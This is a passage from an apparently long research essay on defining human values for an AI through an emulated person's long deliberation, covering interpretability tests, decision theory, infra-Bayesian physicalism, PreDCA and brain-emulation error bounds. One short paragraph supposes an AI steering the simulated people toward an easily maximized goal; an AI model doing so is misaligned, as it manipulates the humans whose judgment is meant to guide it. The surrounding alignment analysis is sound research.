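With such a translation, the complete table could pass the test without containing any moral reasoning. If the table had only the four rows above, we could translate row 700 into the pair (yes, yes), row 800 into (no, yes), row 900 into (no, no) and row 1,001 into (yes, no). To repeat the intervention, we start with (yes, no), replace the second value with the "yes" from row 800, and get (yes, yes). This translates back into row 700, where the answer is "yes", so the table passes. But the moral reasoning was done in writing the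 translation, because whoever wrote it had to judge every question by both of Ada's conditions.

To see whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with more powerful translations. They measured how often the network gave the output the algorithm predicted after an interchange intervention. In one task, hierarchical equality, the network must judge whether two pairs are either both matched or both mismatched. With non-linear translations, networks that still had their random starting weights scored over 80% on this measure. In the original experiments, the first layer of a trained network was easier to match to the algorithm than the other layers, but this difference disappeared with the more powerful translations.

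They also tested language models from the Pythia family on a task about names. After "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", the right continuation is "Ann". Randomly initialised models reached 100% agreement with an algorithm for this task, and the smallest trained models reached 100% or close to it, even though they can't do the task. A model can therefore pass a test meant to detect the method for completing the sentence without being able to complete it.

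The test still has some value. The problem doesn't arise if researchers permit only linear translations, which rotate or stretch the space of internal states without bending it. Sutter and colleagues also found that the translation needed for perfect agreement became less complex as training progressed, so its complexity does seem to indicate something about what a network has learned. But they see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, and other researchers have strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A rule that permits only linear translations could therefore reject a program that contains Ada's reasoning.

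Conversely, one network can match several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which take and return only true or false. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits inside a network could reproduce its behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could align with the same network. One algorithm could also align with different parts of the network.

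For example, two different algorithms can compute whether exactly one of x and y is true. One checks whether at least one is true and then rules out the case where both are. The other checks for x without y, then for y without x, and accepts either. The algorithms use different intermediate variables, but a single network that computes the function may contain matches for both sets. If small networks like these don't have a unique algorithm, we should not expect a definition that refers to "the algorithm Ada's brain runs when she reflects" to pick out just one.

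### The same dispute in decision theory

Decision theorists have a similar disagreement. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recommends that an agent treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output with the best consequences, counting its effects everywhere that function is computed. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. On this theory, the agent should take only the closed box. If the predictor worked by computing the agent's own decision function, then the function's output determines both what the agent takes and what the predictor put in the closed box.

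William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until somebody interprets its inputs and outputs. He imagines an ordinary calculator that displays 12 when asked for 7 + 5, and a foreign one that displays −12. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in the foreign country, the second calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two calculators run the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks nothing in the calculators themselves determines which account is right. Whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm would then also be a matter of interpretation, and functional decision theory would give no definite advice.

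One could reply by restricting the permitted interpretations, as Chalmers and others try to do for rocks, but most of those restrictions don't help with the foreign calculator, because it is a well-behaved device under both interpretations.

A better reply is that the agent doesn't need to settle whether the algorithms are the same. Anyone who sees 12 on the first calculator can predict −12 on the second, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, the predictor's machinery either puts $1,000,000 in the box when the agent is the kind that leaves the $1,000, or it doesn't. An agent can reason about that connection without naming the algorithm. This reply seems right for close copies, but functional decision theory still lacks a full answer for agents who only partly resemble each other, because the theory needs to specify what else would be different if a function had a different output. Yudkowsky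 and Soares admit they have no general account of this.

The dispute matters for Christiano's 2012 definition, in which the AI can affect U only through the people who simulate it and score what it does. The AI must treat its own decision as connected to the simulated AI's. If it concludes that the simulated AI is just another process, U looks constant to it, and it has no reason to prefer any action.

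The same connection creates a risk, since an AI whose decisions can affect the deliberation might try to steer the people inside towards a goal that is easy to maximize. If they never look at the AI, it can't steer them, but they can't reward it for good behaviour either. They could start by ignoring the AI and simulate it only once they understand how to do so safely.

Christiano's more compact version, U′(a), avoids most of this by taking the AI's action as an input.

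### When the same answer is enough

A value definition of this kind returns one fixed number, so two programs may seem interchangeable if they return the same number. If they are, most of the stronger criteria are unnecessary.

This works for Ada's verdict. If people will use the deliberation only for its "yes" or "no" answer to question 1,001, any program that outputs "no" is sufficient.

Two computations can return the same number for U and still guide the AI differently. Suppose the people inside the deliberation would return 0.9 if the AI chose action A and 0.2 if it chose B. The AI chooses A, so U is 0.9. A one-line program that prints 0.9 returns the same number, but an AI that used this program as its goal would have no reason to choose A. To guide the AI in the same way, a program must return the same number as the original for every action the AI might take, including those it doesn't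 take. This is input-output equivalence, with the AI's possible actions as the inputs.

An AI needs slightly less than full equivalence. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change which action has the highest expected score. For example, halving every score would turn 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.45 and 0.1, and the AI would still choose the same action. But reversing the sign of every score, as the foreign calculator might, would make the AI choose B.

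Even full equivalence doesn't guarantee that the AI can use the definition. The objection about replacing the brain data with their cryptographic hash illustrates this. Ada's record has 1,000 bits. If the definition contains only a 256-bit hash, about 2^744 possible records will match it, so a search will almost certainly stop at the wrong one. With a 1,100-bit hash, the chance that any other record matches is about 2^(−100). The program then makes up to 2^1,000 attempts to recover the record before running exactly as it did with the original data.

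After the search, the two versions go through the same steps and respond to interventions in the same way, but an AI can learn about Ada's views only from the version that contains the record. None of the five criteria captures this difference, because they compare what programs do, not what someone could learn by reading them. Whoever writes the definition therefore has to check separately that the AI could learn something useful from it.

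Structure matters more as evidence. Nobody can run (a) for centuries to compare its answer with (e)'s, but people can compare the two programs on easier questions. If they agree on 1,000 questions chosen at random, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of questions of that kind. But this is weak evidence that they would agree on a question that needs far more thought.

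A proof that the steps match is much better evidence. If the two programs start in matching states, and every step from a pair of matching states leads to another matching pair, then they will still match however long they run, and somebody only has to check the rules for a single step. People have used much the same method to verify compilers, the programs that translate code for a particular machine. An author who cares only about the answer would therefore still have a good reason to examine how (e) works.

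The strength of this evidence depends on the translation. If the translation is powerful enough, random networks can pass the test that Sutter and colleagues studied, and so can trained networks that fail at the task. Passing with such a translation is therefore almost no evidence that a program will give Ada's answer. A program would be much less likely to pass by accident if the translation were simple and fixed before anyone saw the results.

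Structure can also matter when there is no fixed answer to compare against. "Ada reflects for centuries in good conditions" leaves out what she reads, whether she has company and how often she sleeps. Suppose we write 100 reasonable versions of those conditions, and a faithful emulation ends at "no" in 70 of them and "yes" in 30. A candidate that outputs "yes" might be Ada in one of the 30, or table (b), which outputs "yes" for everything new. We can't tell which from the output, but we can from the structure, because (b) contains no reflection under any translation simple enough to trust. Structure doesn't help us decide between the 70 and the 30, though, since all 100 are Ada reflecting. The author would have to describe the conditions more fully or add a rule for combining the answers.

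## A formal account of which computations a universe runs

In 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a way to determine which programs a universe runs without looking for a mapping from physical states to program states. The test is whether the physical world would be different if a program's output were different. A server that runs Ada's emulation prints "no", and it would have printed "yes" if the emulation's output had been "yes". A rock would be the same in both cases, so it gives us no reason to think the universe is running the emulation, however we label the rock's states.

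### A belief about programs and physics

The theory has three ingredients:

- Γ (gamma) is a set of computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program on some list. In one of them 7 × 9 is 63 and Ada's emulation answers "no" to question 1,001. In another 7 × 9 is 42 and the emulation answers "yes".
- Φ (phi) is a set of physical universes, each a complete history of everything that happens. One hypothesis might describe these histories in terms of atoms, and another in terms of tennis balls.
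- Θ (theta) is a joint belief about which computational universe and which physical universe are the actual ones.

Each computational universe assigns an output even to a program that never stops. This is harmless because nobody could ever observe anything that contradicts that output.

Θ can leave some probabilities unspecified. An ordinary Bayesian belief is a single probability distribution, but Θ is a set of them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Someone with no idea what a program outputs can include a distribution that makes 0 certain, another that makes 1 certain, and everything in between. The agent then judges each action by its expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. (The set also contains partial distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than 1.)

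### One program and one lamp

Suppose a program P outputs either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. In a connected world, a lamp is on if P outputs 1 and off if P outputs 0. In a disconnected world, the lamp is off whatever P outputs.

The bridge transform takes Θ and adds a third item to each pair of an output and a physical state. This item, α (alpha), is the set of outputs that the physical state leaves possible. If α is {1}, the lamp's state determines P's output, and P counts as running. If α is {0, 1}, the lamp's state does not determine P's output.

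A distribution over these triples belongs to the result if it passes two tests:

- The output is always a member of α.
- Change the outputs by any rule, leave the lamp and α alone, and discard every case whose new output isn't in α. The remaining cases, with α removed, must form a distribution that belongs to Θ.

The table applies the tests to a case where P outputs 1.

| World | Proposed α | Result of changing the output to 0 | Does Θ allow it? |
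|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, lamp on | {0, 1} | Output 0, lamp on | No |
| Connected, lamp on | {1} | Discarded, as 0 isn't in α | Yes |
| Disconnected, lamp off | {0, 1} | Output 0, lamp off | Yes |
| Disconnected, lamp off | {1} | Discarded, as 0 isn't in α | Yes |

In the connected world, only α = {1} passes, so P is definitely running. In the disconnected world, P may not be running, but the last row also passes, so the transform doesn't rule out that P is running somewhere out of sight.

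Many cases fall in between. Suppose the lamp is on 90% of the time if P outputs 1, and 20% of the time if P outputs 0. The two distributions share 20% for "on" and 10% for "off", an overlap of 30%. Kosoy and Appel prove that the overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for P not running, so here P runs with a probability of at least 70%.

### Why ordinary probabilities fail

Suppose we replace the Knightian uncertainty with a 50% probability for each output. In the disconnected world, Θ then gives 50% to "output 0, lamp off" and 50% to "output 1, lamp off". To say that P isn't running, we set α to {0, 1} in both cases. But changing every 1 to a 0 puts 100% on "output 0, lamp off", and Θ allows that case only 50%. The test fails, so P counts as running even though the lamp doesn't depend on P's output.

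Certainty causes the same problem. If Θ contains only computational universes where 2 + 2 is 4, no physical state leaves any other output open. According to Kosoy, asking whether the universe runs a program makes sense only for someone with Knightian uncertainty about the program's result. She says the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always "yes". If the uncertainty were expressed as ordinary probabilities instead, nearly every program would count as always running, and the theory could not distinguish Ada's server from the rock.

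So whether a deliberation counts as running depends partly on the belief of whoever applies the transform. If Θ includes a proof that (a) answers "no" to question 1,001, then (a) counts as running on that question in every universe that Θ allows. This is less strange if somebody in the universe had to work out the proof, because the answer then exists in at least one place.

### Copies and simulations

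In the theory, exact copies of a computation count once, because the first copy already settles the program's output. Kosoy defended this in *14*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, by arguing that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but somebody could put them side by side and then replace them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. It is hard to say at what point the two copies become one. A computer with thicker wires raises a similar question.

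A trillion simulations of Ada in one universe therefore count no more than one does, whereas under a weighted simplicity rule their weights could add up. Simplicity still matters, because Kosoy wants the agent to start from a simplicity prior over hypotheses about the universe. Only exact copies count as one computation. An emulation of Ada that considers question 1,001 alone and one that considers it with friends have different inputs, so they are two computations.

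It also doesn't matter where a computation runs or what it runs on. In the interview, Filan described a quantum universe containing a simulation of a classical one, and a classical universe containing a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that her agents couldn't prefer either universe to the other, because they care about which computations run and what they output. A deliberation inside somebody else's simulation can therefore count as Ada's.

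### Three candidates for Ada

If a server runs the faithful emulation (a) on question 1,001, the server's final state depends on the answer, so (a) counts as running. It would also count as running if somebody had copied the answer onto a sheet of paper, because the writing would have been different if (a) had output "yes". The theory requires only that the world depend on the output, not that the steps of the deliberation take place there. If nobody ever runs (a) on question 1,001, the world may not depend on its answer. A value definition can still refer to that answer, because every computational universe assigns an answer to (a) on that question.

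For (c), where an operator changes Ada's "no" to "yes", the result depends on how much detail Φ includes. If Φ describes only the final output of the simulated world, that output is "yes" whatever the emulated Ada concludes, and the transform can't guarantee that she is there. If Φ also describes the emulated brain, its last state depends on her conclusion, so (a) counts as running with the answer "no". Kosoy and Appel prove that a more detailed description never makes the transform less informative about what is running.

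A definition that names program (a) therefore gets "no", because the operator has changed a signal and hasn't changed what (a) outputs. But this helps only an author who already has Ada's program, since one who has only her record still has to choose between (a) and the larger program that includes the operator.

Program (e) reaches all of Ada's answers by different steps, and whether running it counts as running (a) depends on how much mathematics Θ includes. Suppose a server runs (e) and displays "no". If Θ leaves open whether (a) and (e) agree, the display is compatible with (a) outputting "yes", so (a) need not be running. If Θ includes a proof that they always agree, the display rules out a "yes" from (a), and running (e) counts as running (a) too. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that if some programs' outputs follow from those of others, we can leave those programs off the list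 and work out their outputs afterwards without changing the result.

A proof of input-output equivalence is therefore enough. An author who also wants the steps to match could add to the list programs that output (a)'s internal state after each step, and require the universe to run those too.

### The monotonicity problem

The last row of the lamp table causes trouble for the theory's account of preferences. The original transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy argues that a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. For example, some unknown structure beneath quantum fields could encode suffering people.

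The agent plans for the worst case, so a preference against running a program has no effect. Suppose the agent's loss is 10 if a simulation of torture runs and 0 otherwise. Shutting down the only known server that runs the simulation leaves the worst-case loss at 10, because the simulation might still be running somewhere else.

Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the agent's loss never increase when more computations run, which they call the monotonicity principle. If an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, having both must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst outcome. For a selfish agent, death must be the worst outcome, and another copy with a different history can never be bad. For any agent, destroying everything it cares about must be at least as bad as any other outcome.

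Most people would disagree, since they can imagine worlds worse than no world at all. Ada might reach the same conclusion after her centuries of reflection, but an AI with this kind of loss function could not act on it. It also could not prefer to avoid running (a) on the grounds that centuries of lonely thought would be miserable. In the interview, Kosoy called monotonicity the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. She and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, but they also considered that the formalism might be wrong or that people should accept the consequences.

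In 2025, Marcus Ogren published a reformulation that removes the requirement, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. The reformulation replaces the original "liberal" bridge transform with a "conservative" one. Roughly, the conservative transform keeps only the possibilities in which as little computation runs as Θ allows. In the disconnected world this eliminates the last row of the table, leaving α = {0, 1}. The agent can then conclude that P isn't running, and a preference against running it makes sense.

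The change has a drawback. Suppose there is only one possible physical state, and Θ leaves P's output completely open. Under the conservative transform, P counts as not running. If the agent then learns that P outputs 1, P counts as running, although nothing physical has changed. Under the liberal transform, learning more never adds a new possibility in this way. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning.

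For a value definition, I think that drawback would be acceptable if the theory's learning results still held, but there are few such results so far.

The theorems about the transforms cover finite sets of programs and physical states. Kosoy and Appel also check their account against the standard theory. Suppose an agent is separate from its environment, and nobody can simulate it in situations that don't occur. They prove that the programs that count as running are then the agent's own program on the histories that do occur, and that the agent's expected loss is the same as in the standard theory. But they had not proved any bounds on how much an agent would lose while learning about its universe, and in 2025 Ogren still called the missing theory of learning the biggest hole.

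The application to physics is also unfinished. Kosoy told Filan that she had sketched a proof that the theory reproduces the normal predictions of quantum mechanics with a single universe, in which every measurement has one outcome. If she is right, Leake's worry about quantum forgers is much weaker, because no branch is guaranteed to contain a copy of Ada's question file. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which develops the application, describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

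### Finding the users

An AI can use the bridge transform to find itself, because it can know its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the AI considers what its program would do on seeing one, such as raise its left arm or its right. If the physical world described by the hypothesis depends on which arm the program would raise, then the universe runs the program with a red room as input. The hypothesis needs no separate rule for where to read the observations, which removes the simulators' main advantage.

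Nobody has Ada's source code, so identifying her requires a different method. Kosoy proposed a four-step method called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), which identifies people by their relation to the AI.

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find the programs that are running and determine which of them are agents.
2. Find the AI's precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from existing.
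3. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
4. Infer what the human precursors want, and act on a combination of their preferences.

If Ada wrote the AI's code, she is a precursor, because the AI would not exist if she had gone on holiday instead. In a hypothesis like (c), the operator is also a precursor, because they could have declined to run the simulation. The third step is meant to discard that hypothesis. A decoy built after the AI has started is normally not a precursor, because nothing it does could prevent the AI from existing. QACI, by contrast, only gives such a decoy less weight. If the AI later alters Ada's mind, it still has to serve Ada as she was before the change.

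Her parents and some early hominids are also precursors. Kosoy therefore suggested identifying the user as the nearest precursor, by measuring how soon the AI's actions affect an agent's observations and how soon the agent's actions affect the AI's observations. The definition of a precursor also fails when a hypothesis already implies that Ada creates the AI, because assuming that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to evaluate. To fix this, Kosoy suggested considering less specific versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether she creates the AI.

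To infer what a program wants, the proposal scores each possible utility function U, a rule that says how good each outcome is. In bits, the score is

score(U) = −log₂(share of baseline policies that do at least as well as the program, judged by U) − K(U)

where K(U) is the description length of U. A high score means that U is simple and that few other policies would achieve as much of it. This excludes the exact opposite of Ada's preferences, because nearly any policy would do better by that standard than she does. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that simplicity alone can't exclude it. The formula adds the assumption that agents are fairly good at getting what they want, so it may mistake Ada's consistent errors for preferences.

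One objection is that the highest score might go to a utility function that rewards Ada for doing exactly what she does. Suppose her emulation takes a billion bits and she makes two billion yes/no choices. If every policy is equally likely, only one in 2^(2 billion) matches her, so this utility function scores about 2 billion − 1 billion = 1 billion bits, probably more than any sensible alternative. But under the simplicity prior that Kosoy and Appel had suggested for the baseline, her exact policy has a weight of about 2^(−1 billion), and the score falls to roughly zero. A utility function that took a million bits to describe would then win if policies that do as well as Ada had a combined weight below 2^(−1 million).

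PreDCA infers Ada's preferences from her program, not from the verdict the program would reach after centuries of thought. An author could perhaps use only the detection step and then put question 1,001 to the program it finds. But Ada together with her laptop is also a program that the universe runs and that could have prevented the AI from existing, so the author would still need a rule for what counts as part of Ada.

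Kosoy lists other weaknesses. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier in step 3, and the definition of a precursor might have major holes. Once the AI was confident it had identified its users, it would defer to them only as far as their inferred preferences required.

The classifier may be unnecessary if a further conjecture is true. Kosoy suspects that two physicalist agents who share a universe, start with similar beliefs and can observe much the same things will come to agree. An AI could then be convinced that it was in a simulation only if its user, with the same evidence and enough reasoning ability, should be convinced too. She isn't sure whether the agents would also need similar preferences to agree. If they did, the argument might be circular, because the AI is supposed to get its preferences from the user.

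*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, renames PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and still calls it a hypothesized protocol. She has since discussed a proposal called computational superimitation (COSI). She hopes that people will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on it or a successor, but only after much more theoretical work and tests on small models.

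## How far an approximate emulation can stand in for the person

Candidate (a) is a faithful emulation of Ada, which this report has so far assumed to be free of errors. A real emulation would contain many, because its builders would be working from an imperfect scan and an incomplete theory of how neurons work. The simplest program that fits a finite record may contain errors too. So an author needs to know how much error an emulation can contain and still show what Ada would conclude.

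### Levels of emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some level of detail. Their first few criteria for success cover only preparation: a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. The rest describe a working emulation.

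| Criterion | What the emulation does | What that would mean for Ada |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Functional | Produces basic brain activity, such as sleep and wakefulness | Something sleeps and wakes, but it could be anybody |
| 4. Species-generic | Shows the full range of human behaviour and learning | A person who can reflect, though not necessarily Ada |
| 5. Individual | Behaves more like the original brain than like any other | It has most of her memories and skills |
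| 6a. Social role | Fills a human role, and at best people who know the original can't tell the difference | Her friends accept its answers as hers |
| 6b. Mind | Has the same kind of conscious experience | It feels what she would feel |
| 6c. Personal identity | Continues the original mind | It is Ada, or her survivor |

For a verdict on question 1,001, an author needs at least criterion 4, because the emulation has to be able to learn and change its mind. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the emulation is conscious or is really Ada. Criterion 5 is only a comparison, so an emulation can be more like Ada than like anyone else and still reach a conclusion she would reject. Her friends can't tell whether she would reject it, because they know her as she is now and don't know what she would think after eighty years of population ethics.

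Sandberg and Bostrom also rank emulations by how much physical detail they include, on a scale from 1 (whole mental functions) to 11 (quantum interactions). Level 4 models individual neurons and their spikes, the brief electrical pulses they use to signal each other. Level 5 adds ion channels and currents, level 6 adds the concentrations of small molecules, and levels 8 and 9 include the shapes and positions of protein complexes. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

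How far an approximate emulation can stand in for the person depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour isn't sensitive to the details below some level. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by tracking bits and ignoring electrons. Nobody can predict the large eddies in a turbulent fluid, however, without modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain, like a turbulent fluid, lacked scale separation at every level.

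### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody is close to emulating a human. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that no method had yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual neurons apart. The best results were about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in a roundworm. Most such recordings last minutes or hours, and they often sample too slowly to catch single spikes.

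Maps of the brain's wiring have advanced faster. Researchers have complete maps for roundworms and adult fruit flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses, the connections between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. People had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it.

More of the same data might not be enough. Recording neural activity requires a living brain, but mapping the synapses requires a dead one cut into very thin slices, and datasets that include both from the same individual are extremely rare. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, so researchers also need to disturb neurons and observe the effects. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. For Ada, the most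 worrying gap may be plasticity, the way connections change as a brain learns. An emulation missing a few neurons might hardly differ from her, but one with the wrong learning rule would become a different thinker over a century, even if it matched her perfectly on the first day.

Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body. According to Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the virtual fly walked, flew, cleaned its legs and found food. An earlier version without a body predicted the fly's movements with up to 95% accuracy. These are the company's own claims, and it doesn't claim in its paper to have created a digital personality of the fly. By the criteria above, this sounds like progress towards emulating a generic fly, but it doesn't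 show that the model behaves more like the scanned fly than like any other.

Estimates of the time needed to emulate a human brain run to decades. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by someone who spent a year researching the subject, finds it plausible that its readers will live to see the first human brain running on a computer, partly because brain mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain could take 17 years and $7–21 billion for human checking alone. The essay's estimate is about five years and $100 million. A Stanford project plans to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about its usefulness and feasibility.

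Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue in a recent review that measurement is a bigger obstacle than computing power. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, they expect a model of one living person to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistics about typical circuits, and scans of the person's whole brain. Such a model would be partly Ada and partly an average of other people. It would lie somewhere between the emulation (a) and the statistical imitation (d), and it would be hard to tell which of its opinions came from which part.

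### Why an exact match is the wrong standard

An author might require the emulation to go through the same states as Ada's brain, within some small tolerance. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict definition of this kind. If x(t) is the state of the original at time t, X(t) is the state of the model, and I is the input, then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),

and the difference between x(t) and X(t) must always stay below a fixed limit. For an emulation, F must also be the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of states. No model of a chaotic system can meet this standard for long unless it starts in exactly the right state, because tiny differences grow until the two states have little in common. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so Sandberg and Bostrom think the brain probably fails the test.

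Ada would fail it too. If we could restore her brain to this morning's state, random events inside it would soon send it along a different path. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured how quickly this could happen. They recorded from neurons in the part of a living rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to and a detectable rise in the firing rate of the local network.

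They calculated from this that the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus, which they call pure noise. A brain this noisy can't rely on the exact timing of ordinary spikes, so they concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, in which the information lies in how often neurons fire.

If each of the 28 extra spikes caused 28 more, and so on, the sixth round would contain about 480 million. Activity in the brain doesn't grow like this. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* points out that low, variable firing rates imply that a network's average activity is stable. An extra spike can therefore change which neurons fire while hardly changing the total activity. But the paper also cites experiments in which rodents noticed a rapid series of pulses delivered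 to a single cortical neuron, so a very small disturbance sometimes affects behaviour.

The noise also varies between parts of the brain and between tasks. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice that were moving their whiskers, and tracked the movements closely. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief windows just after a touch. The number of these spikes varied less than it would if spikes arrived at random at a fixed average rate, and the variation was often close to the theoretical minimum. Some of what looks like noise in other experiments may be behaviour that nobody measured. An emulator who gave every neuron the same randomness would therefore get some of them badly wrong.

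A better standard compares distributions of answers. Suppose Ada, restarted many times from the same state and with the same question, would conclude "no" 70% of the time and "yes" 30% of the time. Two runs of a perfect emulation would then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a single "yes" doesn't count against an emulation. The test is whether it would say "no" in about 70% of runs. A definition can refer to all the runs at once, for example by setting U to the average score over every possible pattern of noise.

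Sandberg and Bostrom suggest something similar. In their "softer" form of emulation, the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so its behavior is practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. This is sensible for short periods, but over a century the direction of the errors matters too, because a small constant error can outgrow much larger random noise if nothing corrects it. Suppose each step adds random noise of size 1 and the emulation also has a constant error of 0.001 in one direction. After a million steps, the noise has typically moved the result by about 1,000, because most of it cancels, and the constant error has also moved it by 1,000. After a trillion steps, the noise has moved it by about a million and the constant error by a billion.

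Even the correct distribution needs some stipulation. The biological Ada would age and die long before she finished deliberating, so an emulation that copied everything would eventually develop dementia. The author has to decide which changes in her brain to switch off, and "what Ada would conclude" then means what she would conclude without those changes.

### How small errors add up

Two distributions are usually compared by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the distance is 1% and Ada would say "no" 70% of the time, the emulation says "no" between 69% and 71% of the time. An average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can then be wrong by at most 0.01, so an AI comparing two actions can put them in the wrong order only if their true scores differ by less than 0.02, which an author could probably accept.

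Now let e be the largest distance between the emulation's next state and the real brain's next state when both start from the same state. After T steps,

distance between the results ≤ T × e.

To see why, suppose the two run side by side with their random events matched as closely as possible. While they are in the same state, the chance that they separate on the next step is at most e, so the chance that they separate within T steps is at most T × e. If they never separate, they reach the same conclusion.

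With steps of one millisecond, a century has about 3.2 trillion steps. To guarantee a distance of at most 1%, we need

e ≤ 0.01 / (3.2 × 10^12), or about 3 in 10^15.

That allowance is for the whole brain, so dividing it equally among 86 billion neurons leaves each about 4 × 10^(−26) per step. Longer steps allow a larger e but don't make the task easier. With steps of a day, e could be as large as about 3 in 10 million. But even if every departure from Ada were obvious, confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 11 million days (30,000 years) of testing without a departure.

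No emulation is likely to come with such a guarantee. If e is one in a billion, T × e is about 3,200, and since no distance can be greater than 1, the bound rules nothing out. The emulation might have drifted completely away from Ada or match her almost perfectly.

Which of these happens depends on how the brain responds to an error. If each step also removes a fraction c of any existing difference, the distance never exceeds e/c, however long the process runs. If c were one billionth, half of any difference would disappear in about eight days. The error e could then be as large as 10^(−11), about 3,000 times the earlier allowance, and the distance would stay within 1% even over a thousand years.

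But a brain that corrected everything at that rate would also erase Ada's memories and every other difference between her and anybody else, so after a year it would not matter who had started the deliberation. Real brains seem to absorb most stray spikes, but they keep what they have learned. So the errors that matter are probably those in what Ada's brain preserves. If the emulation's memories faded half a percent faster each year than hers, after a century it would have about 61% as many as she would.

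### Whether long reflection converges

A similar question arises about Ada's opinions, since some changes of mind might fade as she reconsiders and others might determine everything she thinks afterwards. Christiano takes the hopeful view in an online exchange with Kosoy, where he writes that his approach is to let reflection go on for so long that we can expect it to have converged well enough. Kosoy goes further, arguing that the right method of inferring someone's preferences would recover the results of long deliberation without anyone specifying the conditions in detail. In her example, aliens disagree about whether blue cubes are sacred, and she treats it as a logical fact that they would decide the cubes are sacred if they had enough time.

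Christiano was less confident than this suggests. In another discussion with Kosoy, he listed some simple models of people that don't fit the idea of fixed preferences. In one of them, people have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and how these develop depends on the path their reflection takes. He expected real people to be messier than any of his models.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* develops the objection. The emulated person is in effect searching for the best value system, and may settle on one that is merely better than similar ones. The essay considers the reply that the best values might be so clearly superior that almost anyone who had settled on lesser ones would recognize them and move on, but finds this too uncertain to bet the future on. It also raises the concern that small differences in the final values could matter a great deal, because an AI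 that maximizes nearly the right thing can produce a very different world from one that maximizes the right thing.

The word "converge" is ambiguous here, as Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows. An urn contains one ball marked "yes" and one marked "no". Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another with the same mark. If this goes on forever, the share of "no" balls always settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The first draw has a lasting effect, since the expected final share of "no" balls is two thirds if the first ball drawn is a "no" and one third if it is a "yes".

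If the added ball has the opposite mark instead, the share approaches one half on every run. A person who reads mostly authors she already agrees with is a little like the first urn, and one who always looks for the best objection to her current view is more like the second. The share settles in both urns, so if Ada's opinions stopped changing after 200 years, we still wouldn't know whether they would have stopped in the same place on another run.

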